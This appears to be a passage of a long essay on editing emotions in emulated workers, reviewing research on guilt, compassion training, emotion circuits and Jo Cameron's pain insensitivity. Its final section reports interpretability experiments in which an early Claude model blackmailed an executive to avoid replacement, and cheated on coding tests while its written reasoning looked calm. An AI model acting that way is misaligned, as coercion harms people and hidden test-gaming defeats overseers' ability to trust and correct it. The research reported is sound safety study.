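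On a questionnaire about repaying favours and injuries, the patients scored much like everyone else. They were also less guarded when they played the investor, sending other people €5.80 on average, while healthy players sent €3.90. Healthy players risked more when a computer chose the repayment at random than when a person chose it, presumably because they dislike being betrayed, but the patients treated people and computers alike. An emulated worker with both problems might lend to untrustworthy people and be slow to repay anyone it owes.

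β may not measure guilt. Somebody who keeps all the money in a dictator game may feel no guilt because she doesn't care about the stranger, or because she thinks the rules entitle her to it. The formula also leaves out promises and expectations, which matter a great deal to guilt in ordinary life. *Triangulating the neural, psychological, and economic bases of guilt aversion* (Chang, Smith and colleagues, 2011) used a different model, in which people repay trust to avoid the guilt of letting a partner down. If the auditor believes her partner expects $10 back and she returns $8, she feels guilty about the $2 shortfall, even if they both end up with equal amounts. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* (Gong, Brazil and colleagues, 2019) linked psychopathic traits to less guilt of this kind.

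### Guilt and later conduct

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Two Faces of Shame*, in which Tangney and colleagues measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to guilt, to shame and to shifting blame onto others. A year after the inmates' release, the researchers interviewed 332 of them and obtained arrest records for 446. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend during that year.

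Inmates who were prone to shame were more likely to blame others, and those who blamed others were more likely to reoffend. But when the researchers controlled for blaming others, shame was linked to less reoffending, mainly among people whose shame made them want to hide. The two effects roughly offset each other, so shame-proneness alone did not predict reoffending.

The study followed people over time, which makes it stronger than a survey that measures everything at once, but it doesn't prove that guilt prevented any crimes. Guilt-prone inmates may also have had more supportive families or fewer criminal friends. Still, the study suggests that removing guilt but keeping shame could be a particularly bad edit. The worker would still dread exposure and could reduce that dread by hiding a mistake or blaming a colleague, but no feeling would push it to correct the mistake.

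Guilt-prone people also seem to behave better at work. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* cites research by Cohen and colleagues in which guilt-prone people were less likely to lie for money, mislead others in negotiations or do things that harmed their employer. To test whether guilt causes better conduct, researchers have to change how much guilt people feel. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au did this in 2003 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) reports that inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players more cooperative.

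Guilt can also lead people to treat others unfairly. In experiments that Ilona de Hooge and colleagues published in 2011, people who felt guilty gave more to the person they had wronged, but at a third person's expense instead of their own. Similarly, an emulated manager who felt guilty about losing one client's files might work on that client's case all week and make another client wait, instead of bearing the cost herself.

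### Avoiding the facts

People can also avoid guilt by not finding out how their actions affect others. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, tested this with 7,978 people. Each participant chose between an option that was slightly better for them but hurt a stranger and a fairer one. Some were told how their choice would affect the stranger, while others could choose not to find out. The University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025) reports that 60% of the informed participants chose the fairer option, compared with 41% of those who could remain ignorant.

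The researchers also told some participants that others would see what they chose, which should have made shame a stronger motive. This had almost no effect. But those observers were strangers, and Molho cautions that people who could remember the choice and act on it later might have much more influence.

The fall from 60% to 41% is good evidence that many people help only when they can't avoid the facts. It is weaker evidence that guilt is the reason. Compassion for the stranger would also depend on knowing about the harm, and some participants may have skipped the information because they were in a hurry. The researchers found that guilt-prone people responded more to the information, which favours guilt as the explanation, though guilt-prone people may also be more compassionate.

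If guilt makes auditors avoid a folder of letters from pensioners, an auditor who felt no guilt would not need to avoid it. She might read the letters more willingly than her colleagues but do less about them.

### Guilt-prone agents among guiltless ones

Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues have used computer models to study how guilt could survive even though agents that punish themselves for cheating seem bound to lose to those that don't. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the more successful strategies spread. In the 2017 model, each guilt-prone agent counts how many times it has cheated. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent loses points, which represents self-punishment or an apology, and it may then start to cooperate.

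A simplified version with ten rounds shows the difficulty. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Everyone cheats in the first round. A guilt-prone agent then loses 2 points to guilt and cooperates in the remaining nine rounds. A guiltless agent always cheats. A third agent feels guilt only if its partner shows guilt too, and otherwise keeps cheating.

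| Agent | Points against a guiltless partner | Points against its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Guiltless | 10 | 10 |
| Guilty whatever the partner does | −1 | 26 |
| Guilty only if the partner is too | 10 | 26 |

A guiltless agent gets 46 points when it meets one that feels guilty whatever happens. Unconditional guilt will therefore die out if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, although a population that had it would be much better off than one without it. Conditional guilt does as well as guiltlessness against guiltless partners and better against partners who also have conditional guilt, so it can spread. In the 2017 model too, cooperation could thrive only if agents took their partners' guilt into account.

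Checking whether a partner feels guilty takes effort. If this lowers a conditional agent's score by 1 point per game, the agent gets only 9 points against a guiltless partner, less than a guiltless agent would get against the same partner. To do better overall, it needs at least one in 16 of its partners to be conditional agents too. This is hard for the first few such agents in a large, mixed population, but easy if they mostly meet one another.

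*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* places agents in networks where they interact only with their neighbours. Guilt-prone agents can then form clusters that protect them from cheats, and guilt survives under a wider range of costs. Clustering helps even the agents that feel guilty whatever their partners do, because most of their partners feel guilty as well.

These models reduce guilt to a penalty and a change of behaviour, so they show when such a rule could spread, but not that human guilt evolved this way. They still point to a risk for a firm that chooses emotion edits by trial and error. If the firm removes guilt from one worker in a guilt-prone team, that worker may get much better results than the others by exploiting them, and the firm may replace them with copies of it. The copies would then have only each other to exploit, and all of them would do worse than the original team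 did.

### Sanctions, records and rules

A firm could try to replace guilt with punishment. Suppose an emulated auditor could steal $1,000 with a 2% chance of being caught. If she felt no guilt and cared only about the average outcome, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000 to deter her. If she would pay $900 to avoid the guilt of stealing, the theft would be worth only $100 to her, so a penalty above $5,000 would deter her. Guilt lets smaller penalties deter theft, which matters when a worker on a subsistence wage could never pay a large fine.

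A firm could threaten to delete her instead, but this would mean little to a copy it already planned to delete that evening. It could threaten her other copies, but that would work only if she cared what happened to them.

Punishment may depend on guilt to work well. Hopfensitz and Reuben point out that punishment can discourage people from returning favours and waste resources, and that it sometimes barely increases cooperation. Their experiment suggested that it works best on people who feel guilt or shame about what they did. Players who felt these emotions were less inclined to retaliate and cooperated more afterwards. A worker who feels no guilt might see a fine as an attack and try to retaliate.

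Records are more promising, because software could log everything an emulated worker did. That would raise the chance of catching the thief from 2% to nearly 100%, if somebody read the log. The firm could also stage opportunities to steal that the auditor could not distinguish from real ones, and run hundreds of copies of her through them. If she knew about these tests, she would have a selfish reason to behave well in any situation that might be a test.

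But a log reveals forbidden acts much better than neglected duties. If the auditor never opens the folder of letters, her log looks the same as that of a colleague who had no reason to open it. A rule requiring her to read every letter would help with that folder, but it would not make her call a pensioner whose letter seemed confused, or tell her supervisor about a mistake of her own that no rule covered. Guilt can prompt people to do such things because they already know about their own mistakes, while a supervisor has to discover them.

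Sanctions also fail when the person who controls them benefits from the wrongdoing. If hiding the pension shortfall protects the company's share price, the auditor's managers may see what she did in her log and give her a bonus for it. An auditor who felt guilty might still report the shortfall to the regulator. For sanctions to replace her guilt, someone outside the firm would need access to the logs and the power to act on them, and the firm would have good reason to resist.

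## Separating compassion from empathic distress by training

Even if the auditor has nothing to feel guilty about, she might leave the pensioners' letters unopened because other people's hardship upsets her. Psychologists call this empathic distress, which is suffering that is caused by another person's suffering and makes someone want to escape. An employer might want to remove it, both to spare the auditor and to get the letters read. But she may also feel compassion for the pensioners, a warm concern that comes with a wish to help, and removing the distress would do harm if it weakened her compassion too. Researchers have tried to separate the two in ordinary adults through training.

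### Helping or leaving

A nurse who sees a patient wince may feel something unpleasant that resembles his pain, though she knows the pain is his. Klimecki and Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, describe two ways this reaction can develop. She may feel almost as if the injury were her own and want to get away, or she may feel concern for the patient and want to relieve his pain. Preckel and Kanske (2017) stress the importance of keeping one's own feelings distinct from the other person's. A nurse who loses that distinction becomes distressed herself, and she can relieve her distress by leaving the room.

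Leaving can relieve an observer's distress, but it doesn't help the patient. The psychologist Daniel Batson built a series of experiments around that difference. In the best known, participants watched a young woman who appeared to be receiving painful electric shocks, and they could offer to take the rest of the shocks for her. Some of those who refused could leave early, while others had to keep watching. Someone who only wants to stop feeling upset should help only if she can't leave, while someone who wants the woman's pain to stop should help in both cases.

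In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used this logic. People who felt little concern helped less when they could easily escape, but those who felt strong concern still helped. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) took such results as impressive support for the view that concern makes people want to benefit someone else for that person's own sake.

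A concerned person might still help for her own sake, because she might keep thinking about the victim after leaving the room. Later experiments therefore varied how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the victim, and those who felt more empathy still helped more. The escape experiments alone cannot rule out that people help to avoid feeling guilty later.

Batson's results also suggest that distress can motivate people to help. People with little concern for the victim were more likely to help when they would otherwise have had to watch the victim suffer. Similarly, a support worker who can't hang up on a crying customer may fix the problem mainly to stop the crying. If she has little compassion, an edit that removed her distress would remove her main reason to help.

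### Empathy training followed by compassion training

Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues (2013), in *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, trained 28 young women in compassion and 30 in memory. Each group had a six-hour course, evening classes and practice at home. The women in the compassion group pictured someone they loved, such as a child, and concentrated on their warmth towards that person. They then extended that warmth to themselves, someone they felt neutral about, a person in difficulty and finally strangers. The memory group learned to remember lists by placing each item on an imaginary route through Zurich.

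Before and after the training, the women lay in a brain scanner and watched 24 silent clips, each lasting 10 to 18 seconds. Half showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and half showed people doing everyday things. After each clip, the women rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings from 0 to 10.

Compassion training raised positive feelings, even during the distressing clips. It did not lower negative feelings, although the researchers had expected it to. While watching people in distress, the compassion group showed a larger increase in activity than the memory group in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, and in three deeper areas: the putamen, the pallidum and a dopamine-rich part of the midbrain. Earlier studies had linked these areas to reward, love and affiliation.

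Another result also seems to separate empathy from distress. Before the training, women in the compassion group who reported more empathy also reported more negative feeling (r = 0.69), but afterwards the correlation was only 0.15. In the memory group it stayed high. But Klimecki and colleagues think the correlation may have fallen because the compassion group now reported more empathy for the people in the everyday clips, who weren't suffering. Positive feelings rose for those clips too, so the course may simply have made the women more cheerful. *Neuroscience and compassion* also points out that many people treat "empathy" as a synonym for compassion, which makes the empathy ratings hard to interpret.

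At the second scan, the researchers encouraged the women to use what they had learned. The experiment therefore measured what the women could feel when prompted, much like the scans of offenders who tried to imagine a victim's pain.

In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), the same team trained a group of women first in sharing other people's feelings and then in compassion. After the empathy training, clips of suffering produced more negative feeling and more activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, two areas that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's. After the compassion training, negative feeling fell back and positive feeling rose. Activity increased in different areas, including the ventral striatum and, again, the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

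This study is the stronger evidence that sharing pain and feeling compassion are different responses, since the same women practised both. But they all practised empathy first, so their negative feeling may have fallen partly because they had stopped practising empathy. The empathy training had also caused the extra distress. In the 2013 study, which began from the women's ordinary level of distress, compassion training did not change that level. The two studies give good reason to think that people can learn to feel warmth alongside distress, but much less reason to think that compassion training removes distress they would normally feel.

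The groups were also small. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that the 2014 study compared 25 women with 28 who took two memory courses, and that the researchers did not assign them at random. Women who practised more did not change more, which is a little surprising if the practice itself caused the change.

### Whether trained people help more

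In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) measured helping rather than ratings of warmth, which are not evidence of moral motivation. Players of their computer game had a limited time to guide a character through a maze to a treasure. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* explains that each treasure was worth half a Swiss franc and that players could help somebody else open gates to a different treasure on the way.

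People who took a short compassion course helped more in a game than they had before, while people who took a memory course did not. In this study, those who practised more showed a larger increase in helping when the other player could not return the favour. The women in the 2013 film study also played this game, so the two studies probably share many participants and should not count as independent evidence.

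Another group, led by Helen Weng, made a comparison more relevant to emotion edits. For two weeks, some people trained in compassion and others in reappraisal, learning to think about an upsetting event in a way that makes it less upsetting. Reappraisal targets the distress directly, as an edit would. Afterwards, everyone played a game for real money. *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* (Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. The participant had $5 and watched player A, who had $10, give only $1 to player B, who had nothing. Every dollar the participant then spent moved $2 from A to B. People trained in compassion spent more than people trained in reappraisal.

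Spending in that game could have come from anger at A as easily as from concern for B. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* (2015) therefore tested helping and punishment in separate games. When participants could help the victim, those trained in compassion spent $1.14 on average and those trained in reappraisal spent $0.61. When they could punish the unfair player, the groups did not differ reliably. The helping result comes from only 30 people, though chance alone would produce a difference that large only about three times in a hundred.

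The researchers measured giving only after the training, so compassion training may have raised it or reappraisal may have lowered it. The second possibility should worry an employer more, because it would mean that people who learn to soften their own distress become less generous even with their brains intact.

The ReSource Project, a nine-month study of mental training, is much larger. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler and colleagues, 2018) compares three modules, which trained attention and body awareness, compassion and gratitude, and understanding of one's own and others' thoughts. The researchers took 13 measures of prosocial behaviour from a sample of 332 people, before the training and after each module. *Spreading positive change* (2023), a review of the benefits of meditation,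 reports that the compassion-based practice increased altruistically motivated behaviour. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* reports that it did not increase behaviour motivated by social norms.

That fits Weng's finding that trained people helped victims more but did not punish more. It also limits what an employer could expect from the training. An auditor with compassion training might give up her evening to help a confused pensioner, but be no stricter about a false entry in the accounts.

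### Expectations and comparison groups

People who take a compassion course know how it is supposed to change them, and some may rate their feelings or share their money to match that expectation. A memory course does not create the same expectation, so it is an incomplete control.

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 papers from a 2015 search, all on randomised trials in healthy adults, and combined the results of 16. They rated most of the trials weak and none strong. Meditation had no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection. It seemed to raise compassion, but they concluded that this happened only when the comparison group was a waiting list and when the meditation teacher was also a study author.

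The figures from Kreplin and colleagues support the milder conclusion that the well-controlled evidence was thin. They don't show that good controls make the effect disappear. The average effect on compassion was a correlation of 0.37 in trials where the comparison group did another activity and 0.36 in trials with a waiting list. The first estimate was imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.78) just included zero. The effect differed more by teacher, at 0.42 when an author taught the course and 0.26 when an outsider or a recording did, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

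The review also gives evidence on whether training changes behaviour as well as reported feeling. The effect on compassion was 0.43 on questionnaires and 0.27 on behavioural tests, and neither interval included zero. But the behavioural tests included computer tests of people's automatic associations, so the second figure does not measure helping alone.

In other trials, the changes were modest or not clearly specific to compassion training. In *Promoting Altruism Through Meditation*, Wallmark, Safarzadeh and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 42 people to eight weeks of Buddhist meditation or a waiting list. They found only a trend towards feeling concern instead of distress when somebody is in need. In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023), a randomised trial of training by app, compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard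 deviations within the trained groups. It rose after mindfulness exercises as well as after exercises focused on social emotions, so the improvement may owe little to practising compassion in particular.

A stricter test would give the comparison group the same expectation. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) used this kind of control in a brain-scanning trial with 57 people. Some participants took a placebo presented as oxytocin, a hormone that supposedly increases compassion. The same placebo would improve a study of helping.

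Short courses in compassion probably make people somewhat more willing to help a stranger, since separate laboratories found this using different games and the ReSource results are consistent with theirs. The evidence covers only small favours and sums of money.

### Bloom's case against empathy

If people can care without sharing others' pain, they might lose nothing by not sharing it. The psychologist Paul Bloom goes further in his book *Against Empathy* (2016), arguing that empathy, in the sense of sharing others' feelings, makes people's moral decisions worse. A person can share the feelings of one individual, or perhaps two, but not of a thousand, so people guided by empathy give almost no weight to how many are suffering. Empathy is also stronger for people who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself. Bloom would prefer people to act from a more distant compassion and use reasoning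 to decide whom to help.

One of his examples comes from Batson, who told participants about a sick girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who imagined how she felt were more willing to move her ahead of other children, including some who needed the treatment more. An emulated claims officer might similarly favor whichever customer wrote the most moving letter.

This is good evidence that feeling for one person can lead to unfairness, but it doesn't clearly favour compassion over shared pain. What Batson calls empathy is mostly warm concern for somebody in need, which is very close to what Bloom recommends. Compassion training might therefore make the claims officer less upset but no less partial. In either case, the officer would have to correct the partiality by reasoning about the other customers.

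A second reply, which fits Blair's theory of moral learning, is that people may need to share others' feelings to learn concern, even if they need to do so less afterwards. The women in the Zurich studies had presumably spent years learning this way before they were trained to respond with warmth. The compassion exercise also starts with a feeling they already have, love for a particular person, and extends it to others, so someone who had never formed such a bond might have nothing to extend. Bloom's argument is therefore more persuasive about how adults should make decisions than about how people should learn to care.

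An emulated worker would usually be a copy of an adult, and so on the safer side of that line. But the order of edits could matter. If a firm weakened a worker's attachments to prevent grief and later sent her on a compassion course, the course's first exercise might no longer work.

### Practice and deletion

Studies of compassion training provide the best evidence in humans that a person could suffer less from other people's pain and still care about them. Unlike the study of distress in patients on antidepressants, several of these studies also measured helping.

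Compassion training adds a second response to suffering without removing the capacity for distress. Women who took the course in the 2013 study felt as much distress as before, but they had also practised responding with warmth, which may help them stay with somebody who is crying. Consistent with this, the title finding of Weng's 2018 paper is that people who looked more at suffering after compassion training tended to have weaker amygdala responses. They seem to have become calmer without looking away.

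An edit that deleted a worker's distress would leave her with only the compassion she already had. That might be enough for a naturally warm person, but it would not be enough for someone who helped mainly to end her own discomfort, and the two might look equally calm. Deleting distress after a compassion course could still be risky, because a trained person may rely on shared pain to notice that somebody needs her. No study has removed that pain to find out. A firm could test this by training one worker, copying her, deleting the distress from one copy, and giving both copies letters from people in trouble, which they would be free to leave unread.

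The firm would have little reason to take the risk, because it would not have to put every emulation through the course, which is its usual objection to training. It could train one auditor, confirm that she now opened the letters and acted on them, and save her state. Each later copy would start already trained, with her distress intact in case the copy still needed it.

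## Whether one emotion can be removed without changing others

To delete an auditor's distress and keep her compassion, a programmer would have to find something in her brain that produces only the distress, and it may not exist. Some researchers think each basic emotion has a circuit that is at least partly its own. Others think the brain assembles every emotion from the same few ingredients, so no part of it would produce only fear or only grief.

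### Circuits and ingredients

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp listed basic emotion systems in mammals. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that he wrote their names in capitals, such as SEEKING and RAGE, to distinguish them from the ordinary English words. David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs define an emotion more broadly, as an internal state of the nervous system that produces bodily changes, behaviour and thoughts. According to *Animal emotion*, they put conscious feeling in brackets because they do not expect every animal to have it. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* reports that Anderson and Adolphs look for a state that is pleasant or unpleasant, can be weak or strong, outlasts its trigger, and can arise in many different situations.

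The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett defends the other view. She argues that a frightened person is highly aroused, feels bad, and uses the concept of danger to make sense of both. Someone who was just as aroused and felt just as bad, but applied a different concept, might be furious instead.

If fear has its own circuit, a programmer could disable it and leave anger and grief much as they were. If the brain builds fear from components it also uses for other emotions, the programmer can only remove a component. A mind without arousal would lose excitement as well as fear. A mind without unpleasant feeling would lose guilt, grief and the sadness in compassion. A mind without the concept of danger might still feel terrible but mistake the feeling for anger or illness, much as people with alexithymia do.

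In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues combined brain-scanning studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness from 1990 to 2007. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes how they looked for places that responded more to one emotion than to the average of the others. They found no specialised regions. According to *The embodied brain*, every region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other.

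This is strong evidence against a separate brain region for each emotion, but weaker evidence against separate circuits. The analysis used areas of about 10 mm, each containing millions of neurons, so cells for fear and cells for anger could lie side by side in the same area. Emotions might also differ in their pattern of activity across many regions. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Wager, Kang and colleagues, 2015) modelled such a pattern for each emotion. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022) concluded that different emotions share a common basis in the brain. Barrett co-authored both papers, and both could be right.

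S.M.'s case also suggests that emotions are partly separate. She could still be angry, disgusted and excited, so her injury probably did not remove arousal or unpleasant feeling in general. However, she may have lost some guilt and shame along with her fear.

*Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a review covering animals from flies to humans, calls the choice between the two views a false dichotomy. Its author thinks that particular emotions have their own circuits, but that the states these circuits produce are alike in features such as intensity and persistence. If so, a programmer could not use how similar emotions feel to predict which others would change when one is removed. For example, fear might share some cells with guilt and none with nervousness, even though it feels more like nervousness.

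### Where an edit can act

An edit could change how the brain detects a situation, the signal that then controls the rest of the brain and body, or the feeling. The same review describes a "fan-in/fan-out" design, in which many sights and sounds lead to one state, which sets off many coordinated responses.

Suppose a supplier emails an emulated clerk and asks her to send future payments to a new bank account. The wording alarms her, so she stops typing, remembers an earlier fraud, and rings the supplier, feeling dread until somebody answers. If a programmer has edited how she detects threats, the email does not alarm her and she pays. If the edit has weakened the control signal that interrupts what she is doing, she may notice the odd wording but carry on typing. If it has removed only the feeling, she still stops, remembers the fraud and rings the supplier, but she feels no dread.

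None of the patients described so far has lost only the feeling of fear and kept everything else. S.M.'s injury seems to have mainly impaired her detection of danger, since carbon dioxide could still make her panic. EVR's problem was probably closer to a weak control signal. However, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux draws a theoretical distinction between the "survival circuits" that detect and respond to danger and the conscious experience of fear. If he is right, the circuits might work without the experience.

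Pain gives a less hopeful example. Some people with inherited pain insensitivity can notice a pain but do not find it very unpleasant. *Profile*, a blog post about the Far Out Initiative, a group that wants to use genetics to prevent suffering, observes that this is still dangerous, because parents have to argue such a child out of putting her hands on a stove. Detecting the pain isn't enough to keep her away from the heat, so either the unpleasantness itself makes people pull back, or whatever removes it also weakens the control signal.

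### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, has lived for more than seventy years with almost no pain, fear or anxiety. Her doctors noticed this when, at 66, she had a normally painful operation to remove a bone at the base of her thumb. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she rated her pain afterwards at 0 out of 10 and took only paracetamol. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced a badly degenerated hip that had never hurt. At 70 she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

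The likely explanation involves anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH normally breaks it down. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active, and she also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA in and around a neighbouring gene called FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the same deletion but not the common variant, and he is less sensitive to pain than most people but more sensitive than his mother.

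In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) report that making the same deletion in human kidney cells roughly halved the activity of the FAAH gene. They also compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women and found that 797 genes were more than twice as active in hers and 348 were less than half as active. Many of these differences may have nothing to do with the deletion, since unrelated people differ in many ways and Cameron was the only person with her condition in the comparison. Skin cells may also behave differently from brain cells. But even a small deletion can affect more than its nearest gene.

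Her condition is also much broader than the loss of one emotion. Ariel Levy's New Yorker profile of her, quoted in the forum post *A world without pain*, reports that she has never felt extremes of rage, dread or grief. Morphine makes her violently sick, and her wounds heal quickly. She has long had memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. Mikaeili and colleagues describe her memory problems as mild, but an employer who edited a worker to remove pain would not expect any effect on the worker's memory.

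She is warm by all accounts. *Profile* reports that she taught children with special needs and was known for her kindness and patience with very difficult pupils. She goes to political protests and cries at sad films. After her first husband killed himself, she returned to work the day after the funeral, explaining that when you can no longer help someone, "you have to help everyone else". She told Levy that she knows other people are in pain because she can see it, though pain is "an abstract thing" to her.

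If these reports are accurate, a person can care about suffering she has hardly felt herself. That supports Bloom's view that concern does not require sharing someone's pain, and counts against the idea that children need to suffer much to learn concern. It does not refute Blair's theory, because Cameron may have found other children's tears unpleasant, and nobody seems to have tested this.

The evidence for her kindness is anecdotal, and Habib and colleagues did not measure how much she would give up for others. *The Woman without Pain* (2020), a blog post about Levy's article, raises the question of how much of her character comes from her mutations. She might have been kind without them, and there is no copy of her without them for comparison. The genetic explanation for her resistance to pain is also uncertain. *Profile* describes an informal search of the UK Biobank, a large health database,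 which found a few other people with the same combination of variants and no unusual resistance to pain.

Her judgment is harder to assess. Smithsonian Magazine reports that she broke her arm at eight and told nobody for days, and she has often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. *Profile* treats her accidents as very mild and describes her wounds as healing without scars, but Habib and colleagues found multiple scars on her arms and hands. She seems to manage the rest of her life well. An emulated worker could ignore a fault in its own software for as long as Cameron ignored her hip.

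Cameron's case cannot show whether removing pain would also require removing fear. An article about her in The Conversation describes a man who felt pain after a nail went through his boot, until doctors found that it had passed between his toes. Expectation and fear had produced the pain. If pain depends partly on fear, editing either could change the other.

Attempts to imitate part of her condition in adults have gone badly. Mikaeili and colleagues report that none of the many drugs companies have developed to block FAAH has reached the clinic. A major trial in people with arthritis found no useful pain relief. *Profile* recounts a 2016 trial of another FAAH drug in which one person died and five went to hospital. Researchers later linked the harm to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH, so the trial is little evidence about Cameron's mutations. It does show that a change meant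 for one target can cause harm when it affects others.

### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce has argued for decades that biotechnology should abolish suffering in people and animals. He wants happiness to keep varying, because feelings help people tell better from worse. Under the "information-sensitive gradients" of well-being he proposes, bad news would make a person less blissful instead of miserable. In *Profile*'s example, human feelings now run from −50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy), and Pearce would raise the range to between +50 and +150.

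In a simple model of choice, raising the value of every option by the same amount would change only how people feel. A clerk who values a safe contract at 10 and a risky one at −30 prefers the safe one by 40 points. If an edit adds 100 to both, the values become 110 and 70, still 40 points apart. Pearce thinks people could keep as many of their existing preferences as they liked, such as a preference for Mozart over Morrissey.

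This works only if the edit raises everything equally. In the earlier task, rewards dwindle from 10 to nothing, and a worker should leave after three rewards. The worker should still leave then if the edit adds 100 to every step, including the two spent switching tasks. But if it adds 100 only to the steps spent working, leaving after three rewards yields an average of 64.8 a step, while staying forever yields nearly 100, so the edited worker would contentedly stay at the task after it was finished.

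The range might also shrink as it moved up. Suppose a gap of 40 points leads the clerk to choose the safe contract 88% of the time. If the edit shrank the range to a fifth of its size, the gap would be eight points, and in the same model she would choose the safe contract only about 60% of the time. Antidepressant blunting, which weakens pleasure as well as pain, looks more like a shrunken range than a raised one.

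A harder problem is that, besides ranking options, pain interrupts what a person is doing and draws their attention. A fall from 120 to 60 might do the same, but nobody has built such a signal. Cameron did not have one, since she had to smell a burn to notice it. Pearce's proposal also assumes that programmers or geneticists could change how a signal feels without changing its effect on behaviour. Children who notice pain but do not mind it give reason to doubt this.

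### Turning emotion concepts up and down

Researchers have altered emotion-related activity in a language model, though nobody can yet edit an emulated human brain. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, such as "happy" or "desperate", they had the model write short stories about characters feeling that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.

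The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons as a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. For each emotion, they averaged these lists over all its stories, skipping the opening of each story, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The resulting list, called a vector, describes how activity for "desperate", for example, differs from activity for emotions in general. Finally, they removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

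The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In messages that differed only in the dose of painkiller a user mentioned taking, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to a dangerous level.

The researchers turned an emotion up by adding its vector to the model's internal activity as it ran, and turned it down by subtracting the vector. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In chess, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of the time.

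A second experiment, described in Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), tested conduct. The model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report a high of 72% and a low of 0%.

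Turning "nervous" down also made blackmail more common in this experiment, while adding calm made it less common, even though the two edits might seem the same to an employer who wanted a more relaxed worker. Anthropic suggests that reducing nervousness removed the model's hesitation. A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

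The vectors also overlap, so none of these changes affected one emotion alone. Similar emotions have similar vectors, and the main differences among the vectors roughly match how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. Suppose the overlap between "afraid" and "nervous" is 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Adding ten units of "afraid" then also adds six units in the direction of "nervous". Subtracting "nervous" makes the model more likely to use words such as "proud" and "glory", so the extra blackmail may have come from added confidence as much as from lost hesitation. A programmer could subtract only the part of "nervous" that no other emotion shares, but that part might lack most of what makes someone nervous.

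In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. Adding the "desperate" pattern made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to hide these patterns without removing them. It suggests teaching models not to associate failed software tests with desperation, which would edit detection, or strengthening "calm", which would edit the control signal.

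### Limits of the comparison

Sofroniew and colleagues call the model's states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activity. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters to the text at that moment, including the emotions of characters in a story.

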